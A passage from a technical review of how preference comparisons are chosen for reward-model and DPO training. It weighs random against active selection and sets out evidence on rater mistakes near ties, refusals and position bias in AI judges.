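If the large model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the small one in 20%, the guess is right 80% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change that rate. In their data, the large Qwen model's response was longer in 81% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and a judge. A reward model could therefore fit about four fifths of the Qwen labels just by measuring length.

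The same study also casts doubt on single-pair data for downstream training. Data from many models and a judge raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score by 4.8 points, whereas data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Using responses from nine models without a judge helped three of the four models tested, but was much less effective than using the judged data. These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues and with the 0.137 in the table. The studies used different starting models and prompts, and it is not clear which difference matters.

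Labelling by model size also guarantees a clear difference only on average. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked such labels on reasoning problems with known answers. When exactly one of the two responses was correct, the label favoured the correct one only about two thirds of the time.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead selected individual pairs by the judged gap between the two answers. On hard maths problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500. This suggests that models can learn a good deal from obvious pairs, but a random 5,000 might have worked as well. In another test, training improved maths scores even when the researchers labelled wrong answers as better than right ones, so a gain after training does not prove that the model learned from the intended difference.

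## The case for choosing comparisons at random

An acquisition objective that scores one kind of bad comparison too highly will keep selecting that kind. Random selection doesn't score comparisons, so it picks bad ones only as often as they occur in the pool.

If 1% of the earlier pool of 28,000 comparisons contained garbled text, a random sample of 2,000 would include about 20 of those 280 comparisons. An objective that ranked garbled text first would select all 280, using 14% of the 2,000-question budget. If 10% of the pool were garbled, random selection would waste about 200 questions, while the objective would waste all 2,000.

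Random selection is also simple to run, because the developer does not have to score the pool or retrain between batches and can send every question to raters at once. The sample covers topics in roughly the same proportions as the pool, and a reward model's accuracy on a random sample it has not trained on is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole pool.

A random sample also doesn't depend on which model is being trained. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Google's Gemma model on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. They conclude that developers should select data for the model they are training. But their result also means that comparisons selected for one model may suit its successor badly.

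### Looking for confident mistakes

The most direct recent test of random selection pits it against a rule for DPO from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. The rule has two steps:

1. From a large random batch of prompts, keep those with the highest predictive entropy, which means that the language model spreads its probability over many different responses.
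2. Generate two responses to each of these prompts, and ask about the pairs with the largest gap between DPO's scores.

The second step resembles Maxdiff, but it is meant to find pairs that the model ranks confidently and wrongly. As in reward model training, surprising answers produce the largest corrections. With a gap of 2, the correction is 88% of the maximum if the rater disagrees with the model and 12% if the rater agrees. With no gap, it is 50% either way. A wide gap therefore produces a larger correction on average only if the model is wrong about more than half of such pairs. Muldrew and colleagues expected the benefit to come early in training, when the model makes many mistakes.

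In tests on models with about a billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the simulated rater, the rule improved the trained model's win rate by 1–6% on average.

Two identical responses have a gap of zero, so this rule ranks them last. Tests of it are therefore no evidence about rules that favour near-ties. *CoAct* (2026) describes the second step in the opposite way, as selecting the pairs the model is least certain about, so results reported under the same name may not be comparable.

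### A test with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the wide-gap version of the rule with random selection. The study used four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of prompts, about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The simulated raters were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one built for safety (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. The study ran each combination three times and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version, and how much the trained model's accuracy on standard benchmarks changed.

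Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. On harmlessness prompts, each method had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations of model and judge. On general instructions, random selection was ahead in six of nine. Across both sets of prompts, random selection was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The table shows some of the most contrasting results.

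| Prompts, model and judge | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | Accuracy change: random | Accuracy change: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| General, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| General, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

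The two Gemma rows are the best evidence for active selection. Some models trained on random comparisons collapsed, losing much of their general ability, while those trained on selected comparisons did not. Collapse can be hard to see in the win rate. In one example with Gemma and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none, yet the win rate rose above 70%.

However, these averages can depend on a single run. With Beaver as the judge, the accuracy change under random selection had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing. The reverse happened in the last row of the table, where active selection collapsed and random selection did not. Across the harmlessness and general prompts, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of 21 combinations under random selection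 and in three under active selection. If each of these drops reflects one failed run, the difference could easily be chance. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, but they do not recommend it as a default.

The main argument for choosing comparisons at random is that it saves time. One cycle of selecting comparisons and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. When a reward model supplies the answers at almost no expense, using that time for more random comparisons would usually be better. The extra three minutes per cycle matter much less if people have to read every response.

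Oh and colleagues think random selection does well because modern models have already learned so much in pretraining that almost any pair of their responses is informative. They tested only one active rule and used no human raters, so their results do not show that selecting by disagreement or D-optimal design would also fail.

### Questions the model cannot learn

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), an older study, found a different reason for active selection to fail. It tested five models on four datasets for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Selection rules based on uncertainty, disagreement and diversity did not reliably beat random selection, and some did worse.

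To find out why, the researchers trained a model on a whole dataset and tracked its confidence in each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, its confidence stayed low throughout. They inspected 100 of these questions from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the word on the wall?" Others required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, or had more than one correct answer, such as a question about what is on a shelf that holds several objects.

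Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. Unlike a single mislabelled picture, collective outliers cluster together and can make up a large part of the pool. All three kinds of rule favoured them because the model was uncertain about them, its predictions varied under dropout, and they looked unlike the questions it had already seen. The rules selected easier questions only when the outliers began to run out, whereas random selection included learnable questions from the start.

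The researchers then removed the questions with the lowest combination of confidence and variability. When they removed half the pool, active selection was two to three times as efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that the outliers caused much of the failure, but removing them is not a practical remedy, because identifying them required the answers to the whole pool.

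Most of these questions were answerable in the sense used here, since people could read the word on the wall even though the models could not. A reward model can have the same problem if its features do not capture what raters care about. For example, if they do not capture whether a proof is valid, the model may learn very little from an expert's careful judgement of two proofs, and the ensemble may keep selecting proofs to compare.

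There was also little room for any selection rule to improve results on one of the datasets. After training on 200,000 labelled questions, the models improved by only two percentage points when they were trained on the other 200,000 as well.

### Answers from a crowd

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, 2026) is a rare test of selection with human answers. Bıyık also helped develop the case for information gain, so this evidence comes from a supporter of active selection. For each of 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking, navigating a maze and twirling a pen, the program chose 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000.

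The researchers paired information gain with five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. With simulated raters who gave wrong answers 5–15% of the time, information gain significantly outperformed random selection for three of the five. The exceptions were dropout and the researchers' own method, which tracks uncertainty along a few hundred directions instead of across every weight in the network. How uncertainty was estimated affected performance more than how questions were chosen. On a scale that rewards fast and accurate learning, the researchers' method scored 0.25 higher than dropout when both used information gain. Switching their method from random selection to information gain raised its score by only 0.01.

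When Zhou and Biyik used answers that other researchers had collected from crowdworkers, information gain did not beat random selection with any of the five methods. None of the reward models predicted the human answers well, however the program chose the comparisons. They suggest that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which a model of a single person cannot represent. This is plausible, but ordinary mistakes by the crowdworkers could have had a similar effect, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

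Results also depended on the acquisition objective. With simulated raters, selecting comparisons by disagreement or uncertainty sampling did not improve results for the two best methods of estimating uncertainty.

### A prompt that random selection misses

Supporters of active selection reply that a random sample can miss something important. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove this with a constructed example in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, each with two responses compared on two features. For 9,999 prompts, the better response is ahead on the first feature and level on the second. For the remaining prompt, the better response is slightly behind on the first but well ahead on the second.

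A random sample of 100 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the odd one. If the sample misses it, the reward model is trained only on cases where the first feature determines the answer, so it puts all its weight on that feature and gets the odd prompt wrong. In this example, the mistake reduces reward by 9.2 units. Collecting more answers reduces the loss only if the sample includes the odd prompt, which is unlikely while there are far fewer answers than prompts.

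Their own rule selects the pair whose feature differences earlier answers have explored least. In the example, it would select the odd prompt by the second question. They also prove an upper bound on the rule's loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of answers, so quadrupling the answers halves the bound. The bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the reward weights, so it is very loose when raters' preferences are strong.

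Both theorems measure the loss on the worst prompt. In the example, random selection's average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001. The theorems therefore matter in practice only if a rare failure would be serious, as it might be for a prompt about a medical emergency. The rule also cannot distinguish a rare prompt that matters from a garbled one, and would select both because both have unusual features.

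Das and colleagues found that a reward model trained on about 250 selected comparisons of film reviews was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random ones. In a test on dialogue, the model trained with their rule beat the one trained with random selection 60% of the time. For that test, they had increased the share of close pairs in the pool from 43% to 56% so that careful selection would matter.

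### Selecting with the model's own gradients

Lin and colleagues' method, ActiveDPO, applies a similar rule to the language model itself. For each response, it calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to raise that response's score. It then picks the pair whose gradients differ most in directions that earlier selections have not covered. Identical responses have identical gradients, so the rule gives a pair of them a value of zero.

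In each round, the program generated 3,000 pairs and selected 50. Lin and colleagues tested three models of two to seven billion parameters on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. Models trained on ActiveDPO's selections generally produced responses with higher rewards than models trained on pairs chosen at random, by Das and colleagues' rule or by Muldrew and colleagues' rule. A reward model trained on human comparisons both simulated the rater and scored the final responses, so the test does not show whether people would have noticed the improvement. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform more alike on very noisy data and with larger models. With the largest model they tested, ActiveDPO's lead on one dataset had disappeared by the last round.

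After a good first round, Muldrew and colleagues' rule did worse than random selection on that model. Lin and colleagues think pairs with wide gaps exposed the model's mistakes at first, but that later the model was usually right about such pairs and had little to learn from them. Their explanation fits the fact that answers the model already expects produce only small corrections.

The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji et al., 2025) also had a positive result, matching ordinary DPO with about half as many comparisons.

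### How rare the useful questions are

Much of this conflicting evidence makes sense if the value of selection depends on what share of the comparisons in the pool are useful. Suppose a share u are equally useful and the rest provide no information. A perfect selection rule would then reduce the number of answers needed by a factor of 1/u, which is only 1.25 if 80% of the pool is useful but 20 if 5% is.

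Real selection rules are imperfect. A rule that picks a useful comparison half the time would do worse than random selection in the first pool and ten times better in the second. Oh and colleagues' explanation of their results implies that their pools were like the first. Das and colleagues' example is an extreme case of the second, with one crucial prompt in 10,000. This difference between pools may also help explain why selecting by disagreement did not help Gleave and Irving, who used an existing set of summaries, but did help the Google DeepMind team, whose 120 pairs per prompt included many near-copies.

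Even when useful comparisons are rare, a selection rule helps only if it can recognise them. Karamcheti and colleagues' rules could not distinguish questions the model had not yet learned from questions it would never learn. Zhou and Biyik's results suggest that mixed or unreliable answers can also erase the advantage of a rule that works in simulation. Selection is therefore most promising when answers are expensive and consistent, useful comparisons are rare, and the rule avoids repeating what earlier answers have covered. Developers seldom know in advance whether their pool meets these conditions, but they can find out by labelling some randomly chosen comparisons and checking whether the model learns more from the selected ones.

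## How well people answer the questions these objectives select

Researchers disagree about which comparisons to ask for partly because they make different assumptions about raters. Zhao and Jun argue for close comparisons and allow for many mistakes near a tie, as long as the mistakes are random and cancel out over enough answers. Those who favour clear differences see the same mistakes as a reason to avoid close comparisons. Choosing between these views requires knowing how much worse people's answers get near a tie and whether the mistakes cancel out.

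### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical question in Lang and Baum's 1992 handwriting experiment, mentioned earlier, as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People's answers were very inconsistent, and the experiment failed. The paper adds that, according to studies in cognitive psychology, people are usually inconsistent about exactly where the boundary of a concept lies.

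The halving argument leads to such questions. A learner that wants to find the boundary between 5s and 7s can start with a clear example of each, ask about an image halfway between them, and keep halving the stretch that remains. After ten questions, that stretch is about a thousandth of its original length, and a person can no longer see any difference between the images at its two ends.

Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (*Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, 1997) study learners that may get wrong answers to questions near the boundary. The researchers are optimistic because the examples a learner typically meets do not come from that region, so the learner can be imprecise there and still do well. This assumption is less safe for a reward model, because near-ties may make up much of the pool of comparisons when one language model writes both responses to a prompt.

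### When raters can decline to answer

A person who cannot answer a question may say "I don't know" or may give a wrong answer. Angluin and colleagues analyse both cases, assuming that asking the same question again always gets the same reply. A learner that can cope with wrong answers can also cope with "I don't know", by replacing each "I don't know" with a guess. Angluin and colleagues leave open whether the reverse is true in general, but they construct a class of problems in which the number of questions needed with wrong answers exceeds any polynomial in the number needed with "I don't know".

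In one version of their analysis, it also doesn't matter how the learner classifies an image that the person declined to label. For comparisons, this would mean that a reward model may rank a pair either way if raters cannot rank it. Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair correctly, which is much more demanding.

Refusals can even be useful when people decline more often the closer a question is to the boundary, a case that Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi analyse in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016). In the simplest version, the boundary is a point on a line. The algorithm keeps an interval that should contain this point, and asks repeatedly about the places a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along it. If people answer significantly more often at one of the outer places than in the middle, the boundary must be closer to the middle than to that place, so the algorithm drops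 the quarter of the interval beyond that place. It can also drop a quarter if the answers clearly favour one side.

Suppose that as questions get closer to the boundary, the chance of getting an answer and the answer's advantage over a coin flip both shrink in proportion to the distance. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an earlier algorithm needs about a million questions to locate the boundary to within 1%. Yan and colleagues' algorithm needs about 100, because the refusals alone show where the boundary is.

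Refusals help locate the boundary only if they become more common towards it. If people decline 68% of questions throughout a stretch around the boundary, their refusals don't help locate it within that stretch. For comparisons, the boundary is where the two scores are equal. "About equal" answers should cluster there, which fits Bıyık and colleagues' finding that discarding them slowed learning in most environments. But raters may also decline because the text is garbled or because they don't know enough to judge, and this can happen at any score gap. A single "skip" button mixes the two kinds of refusal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by letting raters distinguish "equally good" from "cannot compare".

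Some refusals are temporary. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (2016), give the example of a person sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. A page about basketball jerseys is puzzling at first, but after seeing several, the person settles on a rule and can label them all. If each new page of this kind has a 5% chance of prompting a decision, the person will need to see 20 of them on average. The number of extra questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of puzzling kinds. A selection rule that avoids every kind of question a rater has skipped would save these extra questions, but would never get the answers.

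### Judging similar robot movements

Videos of simulated robots allow more direct measurements, because the simulator's reward measures how much better one movement is than another. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of 1.5-second clips of robots walking or running. People picked the clip that better met a written goal, such as running as fast as possible. They answered 60 questions at each of several reward gaps, and their answers matched the simulator's less often as the gap shrank. The raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, so newcomers might have made more mistakes.

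Mu and colleagues also argue that selecting by disagreement leads to pairs of clips that are close in quality. They assume that each reward model in an ensemble makes independent random errors of the same typical size when scoring the two clips. Suppose the models' estimates of the gap between the scores typically fall within 1 of the true gap. If the clips are equally good, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip typically ranges from about 27% to 73%. If the first clip is better by 3, it ranges only from about 88% to 98%. The same errors cause more disagreement near a tie because the Bradley–Terry curve is steepest there.

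The assumption of independent errors fails for nearly identical clips. Each model makes almost the same error on both clips, so the errors cancel out in the difference between its two scores, and the models agree. The argument therefore explains why selecting for disagreement would favour pairs of clips that look different but are about equally good, but not why it would favour pairs that are nearly identical.

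*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by the same researcher, supports the prediction. Its experiments used a scripted rater that skips a pair if the two rewards are too close. In four tasks, this rater answered 13–32% of the pairs that disagreement selected, compared with 36–50% for a baseline without that selection rule. The CLARIFY method learns from skipped pairs which clips are hard to compare. It favours pairs that should be easy to tell apart, then uses disagreement to choose among them.

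In a test with people, the researchers again answered the questions themselves. They gave 100 responses in each of three runs per method to teach a two-legged robot to walk, and they could skip any unclear pair.

| Selection rule | Pairs the raters could judge | Answers that matched the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 53% | 67% |
| CLARIFY | 63% | 87% |

If the second column counts only the questions people answered, 100 questions selected by disagreement produced about 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, while 100 selected by CLARIFY produced about 55 right and 8 wrong. The difference in information is larger. If every answer is equally reliable, an answer that is right 67% of the time provides about 0.08 bits about which clip is better, and one that is right 87% of the time provides about 0.44 bits.

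Some of the mismatches may not be mistakes. Raters had instructions to compare the robots' stability first, then speed, then posture, whereas the simulator gives each clip a single total. A rater who followed the instructions perfectly could still prefer the clip with the lower total.

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. Five participants judged the same 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, in random order. A reference video showed the ideal posture, and participants chose the video that came closer to it or answered "Can't decide". They had to consider only the height of the robot's body, which could be up to 16 cm too high or too low, and its tilt, which could be up to 8 degrees either way.

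When the two postures were about equally far from the ideal, participants answered "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. They could always decide once the gap exceeded 0.4 on the study's scale, which is roughly the gap between a perfect posture and one 16 cm too low and tilted by 4 degrees. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap, and always right at gaps above 0.3.

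Most of the undecided answers probably came from pairs that looked different but were nearly equal in quality. On this scale, a level robot that stands 8 cm too low is exactly as far from the ideal as one that stands at the right height but tilts by 4 degrees. The two are easy to tell apart, but it is hard to say which is better. Participants could also decide for themselves how much height and tilt mattered, so some answers that Kadokawa and colleagues counted as wrong may reflect different priorities.

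The "Can't decide" option prevented many mistakes. If participants were right on 80% of the questions they answered, 100 of the closest questions would produce 32 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 60 refusals. Guessing at random on those 60 would raise the number of wrong answers from 8 to 38. Participants might do somewhat better than that, because people often have a slight preference even when they decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues' formulas for "about equal" answers can reproduce the split of 32, 8 and 60, and they imply that the same people would be right about 70% of the time if they had to choose.

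A skip option does not guarantee accurate answers, however. The CLARIFY raters had one too, yet a third of their answers to questions selected by disagreement did not match the simulator, possibly because they had to judge movement without a reference video.

In DAPPER, Kadokawa and colleagues use refusals to improve later questions. They train a second model to predict whether a person can judge a pair, and reward the robot for behaving in ways that are easy to tell apart from its earlier behaviour. In simulations with a scripted rater who could judge only large gaps, removing this reward more than tripled the number of questions needed.

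All three studies found that people have more trouble with close pairs, which fits the results of Bıyık and colleagues' user study.

### Disagreement over text

Studies of text usually measure whether raters agree, because no simulator can calculate which of two pieces of advice is better. Zhang and colleagues examined raters' individual answers in two datasets of human preferences. They counted a pair of responses as contested if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had a strong preference.

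| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| What raters did | Chose a response, slightly or strongly, or called a tie | Scored each response from 1 to 5 |
| Agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is perfect) | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Contested pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

Raters had strong and opposite preferences in more than a quarter of the contested pairs in MultiPref and more than 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Such conflicts would be rare if raters disagreed only because close comparisons are hard. Among the contested pairs examined by hand, length was a cause of disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Made-up facts, broken output and other errors were a cause in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

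Differences of opinion between raters do not cancel out as random mistakes do. Asking more people measures the split more precisely, but it does not reveal one correct answer. A "Can't decide" option does not help either, because each rater has a clear preference. Yet a rule that selects comparisons with average predictions near 50% will pick a contested comparison as readily as a near-tie.

The two datasets have no measure of quality apart from the raters' own judgements, so they cannot show how agreement changes with the true quality gap, as the robot experiments can. The original HelpSteer2 release also excluded pairs with high disagreement, so testing an acquisition objective on it would make raters look more consistent than they were.

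### AI judges and the order of the options

Many developers use a language model as the rater. They can check such a judge by showing it the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picks the first response both times, its verdict depends on position. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict on half of all pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias in every judge it tested, usually in favour of the first response.

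Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested judges on close pairs. Four language models each summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries to nearly equal lengths, which reduced that figure to 57%.

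Four judges compared every pair of the rewritten summaries in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, they reversed their verdicts on 24–53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, and on about 36% overall. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, close to what coin tosses would produce, but its reversals depended strongly on position. When the article came before the summaries, it chose whichever summary came first in both orders 52 times as often as it chose whichever came second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article.

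Repeating a comparison in the same order would not correct a bias caused by the order of the options. Showing each order equally often would balance out the bias, but the answers to a close pair would then look random.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they see little difference in quality. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives some indirect support for this. It compared a stronger and a weaker model, and the same model won overall in all ten repeats, whichever came first. According to the paper, position might still matter in near-ties, which it did not test at scale. Judges also changed some individual verdicts when given the same prompt again, even at a setting meant to remove randomness.

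It is hard to predict from the text alone which verdicts will reverse when the summaries are swapped. All of the summaries that Zarei and colleagues compared were close paraphrases, and the pairs with reversed verdicts were only negligibly more similar than the rest. A better remedy was to let the judge answer "equal" and make it assess the summaries on each criterion before choosing, which together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. The judges became more consistent, but this doesn't show that they agreed more often with people.

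The size of the bias also depends on the judge. In a test of 29 questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first response on 21. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be due to chance.

Another common remedy, which the survey of AI judges *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes, is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This turns many unreliable answers into something closer to "I don't know", but requires asking twice. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) shows the limits of this approach. It tested four judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark with reference answers, and their first verdicts matched the reference on 47–51% of the pairs where swapping the order reversed the verdict. This figure was bound to be near 50%, because when a verdict reverses, exactly one of the two orders gives the right answer.

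When swapping the order did not change the verdict, the judges matched the reference only 60–69% of the time. Swapping therefore catches errors caused by position but misses many that a judge makes consistently. The study also found that a judge's internal activations help predict whether its verdict would reverse, which could make the second evaluation unnecessary for some pairs.

### Who answered in the studies of language models

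The main studies of acquisition objectives for language models used another model as the rater or looked up answers in an existing dataset, rather than showing the selected comparisons to people.

| Study | Source of the answers | Answer to a close comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Existing human answers | A person's earlier choice |
| Melo and colleagues | Existing human answers | A person's earlier choice |
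| Zhao and Jun | Existing preference datasets | One fixed answer |
| Oh and colleagues | Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 | The model's preference |
| Asghari and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | A random choice that follows the Bradley–Terry formula |
| Singhal and colleagues (AERO) | A reward model | Always the response with the higher score |
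| Melikidze and colleagues (ActiveUltraFeedback) | A Qwen language model | The response with the higher average rating |

The simulated raters in the last four studies always return an answer. They will judge even garbled text or a proof that most people could not follow, and the program learns from these judgments as it would from any others. These studies therefore cannot measure how often people would be unable to answer the selected questions.

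Reward models can also be much more decisive than people. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork, a large reward model from the same family as one of Oh and colleagues' simulated raters, on MultiPref. When most raters had called a pair a tie, Skywork gave the higher-scoring response a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% when raters agreed on a winner.

Existing human answers include real mistakes, but a dataset may omit the questions that people found hardest, such as the pairs that Christiano and colleagues' raters could not compare. An acquisition objective tested on such a dataset cannot select any questions that were left out. When the CLARIFY researchers answered newly selected questions themselves, they skipped 47% of those chosen by disagreement. None of the language model studies in the table reports a comparable figure.

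## What badly chosen comparisons do to a reward model

Some bad questions only waste the labelling budget, while others change what the reward model learns.

### Spending the budget on coin flips

If 10% of the 28,000 comparisons in the earlier pool are coin flips, meaning that raters pick either option half the time, uncertainty sampling will at first pick coin flips at about that rate, because a new reward model predicts close to 0.5 for every comparison. About 50 of the first 500 comparisons sent to raters would be coin flips.

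Suppose those 500 answers teach the model to predict every learnable comparison with at least 75% confidence. The entropy of its prediction for a learnable comparison is then at most 0.81 bits. A coin flip has higher entropy whenever the model's prediction is between 0.25 and 0.75, and new answers keep pulling that prediction back towards 0.5. If the model can ask 2,000 questions, uncertainty sampling would use the remaining 1,500 on the 2,750 coin flips still in the pool. In total, 1,550 questions would teach the model nothing, compared with about 200 under random selection.

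Real models learn more gradually, but learnable comparisons still drop down the ranking as the model learns them, while comparisons with random labels stay at the top.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) measured this effect with handwritten digits. The pool held 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, and the program chose five images at a time to label. When it chose by the entropy of a single network's predictions, accuracy peaked at 50%. The study's own method, which looks for images unlike those already labelled, reached 70% with 240 labels. In a pool of only clear digits, entropy selection was slower than the other methods but still reached 90%, so the ambiguous images probably held it back in the mixed pool. However, the mixed pool was 98% ambiguous, which is far worse than 10%.

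In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues studied rules for choosing which labelled examples to train on. One rule picks the examples the model currently predicts worst. On a set of small photographs, models trained with this rule reached 90% accuracy with clean labels but 28% after the researchers randomly changed a tenth of the labels. Training on examples in random order gave 87% with clean labels and 85% with the changed ones.

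Their remedy resembles information gain. They train a second model on separate data and subtract its error on each example from the first model's error. If neither model can predict a label, the example gets a low score. This rule reached 91% with the noisy labels.

The evidence is less direct for human comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed on their summaries because the answers to some pairs were so random that the randomness outweighed what the model could still learn. They did not test this explanation separately.

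### Shrinking the score gaps

Coin flips can also distort the answers to good questions. Suppose attentive raters would pick the better response 95% of the time, but 30% of the answers are random guesses. The better response then wins

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%

of the time. A reward model fitted to these answers estimates a score gap of 1.48 instead of 2.94. The table shows the effect of the same guessing rate on other pairs.

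| Win rate without guessing | True gap | Win rate with 30% guesses | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 81.5% | 1.48 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84.3% | 1.68 |

The fitted rewards keep the responses in the same order, but large gaps between them shrink the most. No fitted gap can exceed 1.73, however bad the worse response is. Collecting more answers does not correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong gap more precise.

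A developer who knows the guessing rate can correct for it by building it into the choice model. Assuming that one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues did, would raise the fitted gap for the 95% pair from 1.48 to 1.73. Assuming the true rate of 30% would restore it to 2.94.

Random answers shrink the gaps only if they occur more often than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used simulated raters that followed this model, and noise changed 33.6% of their 300,000 answers. The relationship that the study had found between data and performance still held, though the paper suggests that it may take more comparisons to appear clearly.

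*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested heavier noise on an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks pairs of responses correctly, was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half the labels were random, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were. By the arithmetic above, replacing half the answers with guesses would cut a gap of 2.94 by two thirds, to 0.97, though this is an inference from the choice model rather than a measurement. Accuracy fell much less, which makes sense because RewardBench checks only the order of the scores.

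Shrinkage can also change the order of responses if it affects some qualities more than others. Suppose an accurate response should score 2.94 higher than an inaccurate one, and a friendly response should score 2 higher than a curt one. Raters judge friendliness easily but guess 30% of the time when two responses differ in accuracy. If each comparison tests one quality, the reward model learns a difference of 1.48 for accuracy and 2 for friendliness. It therefore scores a friendly, inaccurate response 0.52 above an accurate, curt one, when the accurate one should be ahead by 0.94.

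### Rewarding the raters' habits

Raters who cannot judge a comparison may fall back on a habit instead of guessing at random. Suppose that length is unrelated to quality, and that raters recognise quality in 70% of comparisons and pick the better response in 95% of those. In the other 30%, they pick the longer response.

The better response wins 96.5% of the time when it is longer and 66.5% of the time when it is shorter. A reward model with one feature for quality and one for length can fit both figures exactly with weights of 2.00 on quality and 1.32 on length. The correct weights are 2.94 and 0.

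Suppose an acquisition objective doubles the share of comparisons that raters cannot judge, to 60%. The values become 1.70 for quality and 2.19 for length, and the reward model scores a long, bad response above a short, good one. If raters guessed at random instead of following a habit, the good response would still score higher.

Raters' habit of picking the first response has a different effect, because a reward model scores each response separately, without information about its position. If the program shuffles the order, the habit adds random errors, which shrink the gaps between scores. If the newest model's response always comes first, the reward model learns to score that model's style higher.

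Gleave and Irving describe a project in which the trained model seems to have picked up a habit of the raters. Its researchers collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries, and the model learned to copy the opening sentences of each article. They blamed time pressure on the raters, who could approve copied text quickly because it was bound to be accurate. A later team collected its data more carefully, and its model's summaries outperformed human-written ones. That fits the explanation, although the better data may have helped in other ways too. The copying was observed, but the idea that an acquisition objective would make such habits worse rests on arithmetic like the example above.

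### Recording ties and split votes as clear wins

A rater who has to choose between two equally good responses produces a winner and a loser, just as in an easy comparison. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that this also shrinks the fitted gaps. They use the same model of ties as Bıyık and colleagues, with its noticeability threshold δ, and assume that raters choose at random when forced to break a tie. If the true gap is g, their result simplifies to

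fitted gap = ln[(e^g + c) / (e^(−g) + c)], where c = (e^δ + e^(−δ)) / 2

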